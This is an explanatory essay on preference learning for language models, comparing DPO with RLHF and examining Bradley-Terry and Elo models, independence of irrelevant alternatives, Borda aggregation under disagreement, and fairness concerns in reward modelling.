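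Replacing rewards with log-ratios does not limit the preferences DPO can represent. Rafailov and colleagues proved that, under mild assumptions, every reward function equals β times some policy's log-ratio plus a constant that depends only on the prompt. This constant affects neither the choices nor the best policy, and DPO sets it so that Z equals 1, much as Bradley and Terry made their weights sum to 1.

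### Elo ratings as Bradley-Terry estimates

The course textbook also connects Bradley-Terry to the Elo system, which chess organisations use to rate players. After each game, the winner takes points from the loser, and takes more if the result was unexpected. The slides on learning from Stanford University write the update to A's rating after a game against B as

new rating = old rating + K(y − p),

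where y is 1 if A won and 0 if A lost, and p is the probability of a win that the old ratings implied. B's rating changes by the same amount in the other direction.

For a single game, y − p is the slope of the Bradley-Terry log-likelihood with respect to A's rating. Each Elo update is therefore a small step of **stochastic gradient ascent**, with step size K, towards ratings that make the latest result more probable. If A and B already have the right ratings, p is 2/3, so A gains K/3 for a win and loses 2K/3 for a defeat. A wins twice as often as it loses, so the changes cancel out on average. The DPO update uses the same measure of surprise, weighting each comparison by 1 − p. When Rafailov and colleagues removed this weight, the language model could degenerate.

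If K is constant, each new result moves the Elo ratings, so they never settle. They converge to the maximum-likelihood estimates only if K shrinks over time. A constant K makes sense for chess players, whose strength changes, but less sense for a chatbot whose developer has stopped training it. Stanford University lists Chatbot Arena, where visitors vote for one of two chatbots' answers, among the uses of Elo.

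The AI company Anthropic used the Elo scale without the Elo updates. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), it estimated Elo scores from all its crowdworkers' comparisons by maximum likelihood. Its *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* (2023) converts a gap in reward-model scores to Elo points by multiplying it by 400/log 10, or about 174. The gap of 0.69 between A and B is then 120 Elo points.

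### With or without a separate reward model

Koyejo's lecture gave three arguments for a separate reward model: developers can reuse it, they can examine it to learn about people's preferences, and it builds useful assumptions into training.

Stiennon and colleagues provide evidence for the first two. Their larger reward model, trained on summaries of Reddit posts, agreed with raters about news summaries 66.5% of the time, almost as often as the raters agreed with each other. They also found a bias towards longer summaries when they tested the model on summaries that people had edited to improve them. When the improved version was shorter, the model preferred it only 62.6% of the time, compared with 76.4% for human judges. Developers can also compute DPO's log-ratio for any answer and test it in the same way, which weakens the case for examining a reward model.

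On the other side, according to the slides, an extra step can add errors. They describe DPO as "more stable" and attribute RLHF's instability to "the reward model optimization". Rafailov and colleagues attribute it to the next step, reinforcement learning, where the estimated direction of improvement can vary widely from sample to sample. Fitting the reward model is ordinary supervised learning, though it can also go wrong. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* reports that training a reward model with 175 billion parameters could be unstable, and uses one with 6 billion.

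The original experiments compared DPO with proximal policy optimization (PPO), then the standard reinforcement-learning algorithm for RLHF, on models of up to 6 billion parameters. With GPT-4 as the judge, DPO's summaries of Reddit posts beat human-written ones 61% of the time, against 57% for PPO. Human judges preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's in 58% of comparisons. DPO's performance also dropped less when the researchers made the models' sampling more random. The PPO model in the dialogue test was a poor benchmark because it came from another source and never outperformed Pythia-2.8B, a language model with no preference training.

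These results concern the quality of the finished models. To measure the stability of training, researchers would need to repeat each method from different random starting points and compare how much the results vary. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) repeats the claim that DPO is more stable, but it presents this as a benefit of dropping the reward model and reinforcement learning, not as an experimental finding. The argument is reasonable, since DPO trains on a fixed set of answers while PPO keeps sampling from a model that is changing. It supports calling DPO simpler and easier to train, but not concluding that DPO produces better models.

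A stable method can also converge to a bad policy. Suppose people have compared only A with B. The DPO loss then depends only on the ratio of the policy's probabilities for A and B, which should be 4 to 3. The policy with probabilities of 0.42, 0.32 and 0.26 for A, B and C meets this condition, but so does one with 0.04, 0.03 and 0.93, which nearly always gives answer C. RLHF with a reward model would sample C during training, score it and penalise such a large departure from the reference policy. But the reward model's score for C would be an extrapolation and could be wrong.

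### Comparisons and automatic checks

Some tasks need no human comparisons. A program can check the answer to a math problem or run tests on code, and reinforcement learning can use the result as the reward. The formula for the best policy still applies, because it holds for any reward, but the Bradley-Terry model is not used. Comparisons are most useful when a program can't check the result, as with the tone of a reply or the quality of a summary.

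Recent sources indicate that training on comparisons remains common. Tang and Feng wrote in October 2025 that the alignment of language models had "predominantly relied on pairwise preference optimization". According to RLHF Book's *Lecture 6*, developers now put a model through many rounds of feedback and optimisation after its initial training, with DPO as one of several interchangeable optimisation methods. Neither statement establishes how much of training depends on comparisons. Tang and Feng were describing only alignment, so automatically checked rewards could still account for most of the computing power developers use for reinforcement learning.

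## Where do the assumptions fail, and how much does it matter?

Suppose half of a town's commuters drive and half take a red bus. The bus company then paints half its buses blue and changes nothing else. Independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) requires the odds between the car and the red bus to stay at 1 to 1. Nobody has a reason to prefer one colour of bus to the other, so the logit formula gives each of the three options a third of the commuters. It therefore predicts that the repainting would move one commuter in six from the car to the bus. More plausibly, half would still drive and a quarter would ride each colour of bus.

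The logit model wrongly assumes that noise is independent across options. A commuter who dislikes the red bus will dislike the blue one for the same reasons. Koyejo's slides present a fix that draws the noise for all the options from a joint normal distribution, which allows correlations. But Cherapanamjeri and colleagues proved that paired comparisons cannot reveal those correlations.

### Menus of two and menus of four

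The same problem arises with text. In *RLHF and IIA*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2023) give the example of a language model that guesses someone's favourite pet and can answer "dog", "cat" or "feline". If all three answers have equal scores, the logit model gives each a probability of one third, although "feline" is only another word for "cat". Almost any answer can be reworded like this, so Xu and colleagues conclude that people's preferences between texts violate IIA.

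For most reward models this does little harm. IIA concerns what happens when the set of options changes, and people who compare two answers always have two options. If "dog" ties with "cat" and also with "feline", equal scores describe both results correctly. The scores would mislead only in predicting a choice among all three, and RLHF uses them only to find answers that score well. Xu and colleagues find the flaw mild when developers fit a reward model to pairs and then optimise against it.

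Larger menus are riskier. Suppose 60% of people like short answers and 40% like long ones, and each menu has two short answers and one long one. The people who like short answers split their votes, so each short answer gets 30% and the long answer gets 40%. A logit fit then scores the long answer 0.29 higher than each short one, and RLHF trains the model to write long answers, which most people don't want. If each menu had one answer of each kind, the fit would score the short answer 0.41 higher.

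Xu and colleagues produced this reversal in actual reward models. Their single prompt asked whether Oppenheimer won a Nobel Prize, and they collected concise answers from GPT-3.5 and more informative ones from GPT-4. GPT-4 also simulated the annotators, with instructions that favoured informative answers 70% of the time. A reward model trained on 800 pairs, with one answer from each source, picked the preferred answer in about 70% of test cases. Another, trained on 800 sets of one GPT-3.5 answer and three GPT-4 answers, was right less than half the time. GPT-4's answers still won about 70% of the votes, but these were split among three answers, so each got about 23%, while the single GPT-3.5 answer got 30%.

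The experiment used one prompt, simulated annotators and a lopsided menu, so it shows that the reversal can happen but not how often it does. The theory in the same paper gives some idea of when to expect it. If a language model writes the popular kind of answer 80% of the time and each menu has four answers, that kind loses unless about two-thirds of people prefer it. A model that is already good at pleasing the majority is therefore more prone to the reversal.

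Ziegler and colleagues' method was open to this error because it used menus of four. The InstructGPT researchers avoided it by splitting full rankings into pairs. Splitting a single best-of-four choice into pairs would not have helped. In Xu's experiment, each win for the GPT-3.5 answer would count as three paired wins, while each win for a GPT-4 answer would count as only one against GPT-3.5, so GPT-3.5 would still come out ahead. According to the lecture notes *Preferences and How to Learn Them*, IIA is what allows researchers to break larger choices into pairs.

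Comparing answers in pairs does not prevent the problem under every training method. Inclusive learning tries to make a language model give each kind of answer in proportion to the share of people who prefer it. Xu and colleagues consider a case where 60% of people prefer a kind of answer with 10 possible wordings and 40% prefer a kind with 100. The trained model gives the more popular kind only 13% of the time, because each extra wording of the other kind adds to that kind's total probability. They expect this to favour long answers, which people can word in many more ways.

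### How far people depart from IIA

Some of the best recent measurements concern judgments of similarity. In *Measuring IIA Violations in Similarity Choices with Bayesian Models*, Sales Corrêa, Sankagiri and colleagues (2025) showed paid participants a picture of a food and asked which of three or four others was most like it. They designed the options in one survey to provoke violations and generated those in another at random. In the first survey, when they added a strawberry to the kiwi and the raspberry, more people chose the kiwi. When they added a pear instead, more chose the raspberry.

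Responses in both surveys violated IIA. If people had obeyed it, a standard goodness-of-fit test would find departures this large in fewer than about one survey in 50,000, though a more cautious Bayesian test put the chances at 4% and 0.6%. Surprisingly, the violations were as bad with random menus as with designed ones. In both surveys, changing the menu typically shifted an option's score by about 14% of the spread in scores between options. With the random menus, a typical shift would turn an even split between two options into roughly 57 to 43. That matters to anyone who needs accurate probabilities, but it would rarely reverse a clear preference.

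A mixed population can also violate IIA even when each person in it obeys the axiom. Sales Corrêa and colleagues tested whether their participants answered alike. The test rejected this hypothesis at first, but not after they removed one outlier, so they attribute the violations to the menus rather than to differences between participants. That is reasonable for judgments of whether a kiwi resembles a pear. Preferences between chatbot answers are more subjective, so disagreement between people is probably a bigger source of error there.

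### When people disagree

Disagreement causes problems even when people compare only two answers at a time. Suppose 55% of people rank three answers A, B, C and the other 45% rank them B, C, A. A beats both B and C by 55 to 45, while everyone prefers B to C. An answer's **Borda score** is its average win rate against the other answers. B's is 72.5%, the average of 45% and 100%, and A's is 55%, so B scores higher even though a majority prefers A to each of the others.

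A single Bradley-Terry fit to everyone's comparisons puts B first, provided that each pair is equally common. At the best fit, each answer's predicted wins add up to its observed wins. An answer with a higher score always has more predicted wins, so the scores must follow the Borda order. In the example, the fitted scores are 0.53 for B, 0 for A and −0.99 for C, which imply these win rates:

| Comparison | Actual | Fitted |
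|---|---|---|
| A beats B | 55% | 37% |
| A beats C | 55% | 73% |
| B beats C | 100% | 82% |

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that the Borda order holds for any "hidden context", their term for whatever affects people's choices but is missing from the reward model's input, such as the annotator's identity, mood or instructions. Stanford (2026) lists Laidlaw as a guest lecturer for the course's autumn 2026 run.

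B is arguably a reasonable winner, since nobody ranks it last and 45% of people rank A last. A stronger objection to Borda scores is that they don't reflect how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for college. Suppose 80% of users lose 1 unit of utility from the information and 20% gain 10. The average user gains 1.2 units, but answers that include the information lose four out of five comparisons, so RLHF teaches the chatbot to leave it out.

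Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that comparisons alone, however many there are, do not always determine which option has the highest average utility, so a better algorithm cannot fully solve this problem. The Borda order matches the order of average utilities when the hidden variation is independent and follows the same well-behaved distribution for every option, as in Thurstone's Case V. The Pell Grant example does not meet this condition because one option divides people much more than the other.

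Borda scoring also lets people benefit from lying about their preferences. If A's supporters falsely claim to prefer C to B, B's total falls to 0.90 and C's rises to 1.00, so A wins with 1.10.

### Attempts at a remedy

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose giving each answer a distribution of scores instead of a single score. In one version, each answer has a normal distribution with its own mean and spread, and the chance that one answer beats another follows Thurstone's law with the correlation set to zero. A wide spread indicates that people disagree about the answer.

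The researchers tested this on Anthropic's comparison data, in which raters chose the more helpful answer in one half and the more harmless answer in the other. The reward model's input does not include which criterion the raters used. When the researchers trained the normal version on one half alone, the answers' text accounted for 89% of the variation in scores for helpfulness and 77% for harmlessness. On the combined data this dropped to 53%, so the method detected the conflict without that information.

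The researchers also counted how often reward models scored a harmful answer above a safe one on jailbreak prompts, which people write to get round a chatbot's safeguards. A standard reward model trained on the combined data did so 25.1% of the time. Without a penalty for widely spread scores, the two distributional versions did worse, at 30.5% and 32.1%. Adding the penalty cut these rates to 20.3% and 13.4%. Agreement with raters about helpfulness was then about 66%, compared with 68.2% for the standard model. These results are for reward models, not chatbots trained with them. Caution is a good response to disagreement about harm, but not to every disagreement. In the Pell Grant case, the same penalty would push the useful answer down further.

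Other researchers have changed the aim of the fit. In *The Sign Estimator*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025) replace the usual loss with a classification loss, which is based on whether the scores predict each choice correctly. In the example, the ranking that gets the fewest choices wrong is A, B, C, so A wins. They prove that their method recovers the order of average utilities under assumptions they call mild. The impossibility result makes some assumptions unavoidable. In *Population-Proportional Preference Learning from Human Feedback*, Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025) want the trained model to reflect each opinion in proportion to how many people hold it. In the example, the model would give A about 55% of the time and B about 45%. Choosing between these aims requires a judgment about fairness, so it can't be done from data alone.

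Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) proved in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that when the Bradley-Terry model is wrong, the standard fit converges to the closest Bradley-Terry model. The closest model is the one with the smallest KL divergence between actual and predicted choice probabilities, averaged over pairs and weighted by how often each pair appears in the data.

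More data makes the fitted scores more precise, but it does not make the model true. A simulation with 16 items compared data that followed the model with data that did not. After 131,072 comparisons, the fitted scores were close to their targets in both cases, but the predicted choice probabilities were off by an average of 6.6 percentage points when the model was wrong and 2.8 when it was right.

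Pukdee and colleagues also show that the model holds if, for a given prompt, the process that produces the preferred answers is independent of the one that produces the rejected answers. A data set in which people made each preferred answer by editing the rejected one breaks this condition. The model could still fit such data, but it isn't guaranteed to.

### DPO and the Borda score

*Aggregation*, the Stanford textbook's chapter on combining preferences, includes a theorem that extends the Borda result to DPO. Under this theorem, DPO multiplies each response's reference probability by a factor proportional to the response's Borda score.

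The derivation equates predicted and observed win rates, which implies only that the factors have the same *order* as the Borda scores, not that they are proportional to them. If one of two responses wins 80% of the time, their Borda scores have a ratio of 4. The DPO loss is lowest when the penalty weight β times the logarithm of the ratio between the factors equals log 4, which makes that ratio 4^(1/β). When β is 1, the ratio is 4, as the theorem requires, but when β is 0.1, it is 4^10, or more than a million. With three responses, proportionality can fail even when β is 1. In the earlier example, B's factor would be 1.7 times A's, although its Borda score is only 1.3 times A's.

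Stanford University's summary for instructors is closer to the truth in saying that DPO "implicitly optimizes the Borda score". DPO gives the largest boost to the response with the highest Borda score, but another response may remain more likely if the reference policy strongly favoured it.

A warning box in the chapter lists ways the result can fail in practice. Developers may oversample some kinds of answer, such as long or controversial ones, and different groups of annotators may judge different pairs. In the example, if nobody compared B with C, the fit would put A first, because B's unanimous wins over C would be missing from the data.

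CS 329H also teaches that the Borda interpretation fails when the Bradley-Terry model is wrong, for instance because preferences are cyclic. This is too pessimistic, because Siththaranjan and colleagues' theorem covers any set of pairwise win rates. The fitted model still ranks the options in Borda order as long as the pairs are sampled evenly. The result is informative because the Bradley-Terry model is often wrong. If it were right, majority votes, Borda scores and utilities would all give the same order.

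### Choices and wants

So far the choices have at least counted as evidence of what people want. The **inversion problem** is the difficulty of working back from behaviour to wants when behaviour also depends on circumstances. Stanford's *Whose?*, the chapter on whose preferences should count, writes it as

P(B | M, C) ≠ P(B | M),

where B is behaviour, M is the person's state of mind and C is the context. Someone who eats Doritos whenever they are in the pantry may still wish to eat better, and a doctor's late-afternoon prescriptions may reflect tiredness more than medical judgment. Annotators tire as well, so their later labels may be worse than their earlier ones.

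Stanford's *Whose Preferences?*, the slides for the chapter, presents this as an objection to IIA. Its example is an imaginary conference with 10,000 papers and 5,000 reviewers. A reviewer who has just read two similar papers may not want a third, an outstanding paper can make a decent one look mediocre, and a heavy workload reduces tolerance for marginal papers. Only the case of the outstanding paper clearly violates IIA, because adding that paper to the options changes the relative odds of choosing the others. A tired reviewer's choices may satisfy IIA at any one moment but differ from the same reviewer's choices the next morning. The underlying objection, that a fixed utility for each paper leaves out the reviewer's situation, applies to all three cases.

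The slides partly address this by including context in the model. The proposed formula subtracts λn from a reviewer's utility for a paper, where n is the number of papers already reviewed and λ is the utility lost for each one. This can explain why a busy reviewer declines papers, but not why the reviewer's preference between two papers would change, because both utilities fall by λn and the gap stays the same. The effect of workload would have to differ between papers to explain that change, for example if long papers lost more appeal than short ones.

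Even a good model of context doesn't fully solve the inversion problem. It could predict that a person picks Doritos at night and fruit in the morning, but someone would still have to decide which choice to treat as the real preference. Stanford suggests asking annotators how confident they are and letting them deliberate before they choose, because both methods add information that the choices alone lack.

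### Who bears the cost

CS 329H argues that assuming independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) is unfair as well as inaccurate. A simple model fits a reviewer with a light load and a flexible schedule well, because that reviewer's preferences are fairly stable. An overburdened reviewer's preferences shift with workload and fatigue, so the model fits them badly and an AI assistant built on it helps that reviewer less. Junior researchers and people with caring responsibilities are more likely to be overburdened. If they stop using the assistant, it collects less data from them and serves them even worse.

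The first part of this argument is statistically sound. A model that leaves out workload will do worst for the people whose choices depend on it most, though this is due more to the omission than to IIA. The size of the effect is unknown because the peer-review case is an illustration with assumed numbers. In the chapter's simulation, junior reviewers have high loads and load-dependent preferences from the start, so the worse fit for them follows from the setup.

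The claim that the gap grows is equally hypothetical. On the slides, a 10% advantage for one group becomes 40% after 15 rounds of feedback. In a worked example in the chapter, a 10% sampling bias can lead to a 40% gap after a single cycle. The chapter's formula raises the ratio between the groups' quality of service to the power 1.2 each round, so a 10% advantage becomes a more than fourfold one by round 15.

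The growth depends on that exponent being above 1, which means extra data bring increasing returns. If it were below 1, the gap would close. Diminishing returns seem more likely, at least for the accuracy of the scores. In Pukdee and colleagues' simulation, about a thousand times as much data cut the error in the fitted scores by only 60%. So Stanford's advice to test whether violations are concentrated in particular groups is more useful than the forecast. A conference could start by comparing the model's prediction errors for reviewers with light and heavy loads.
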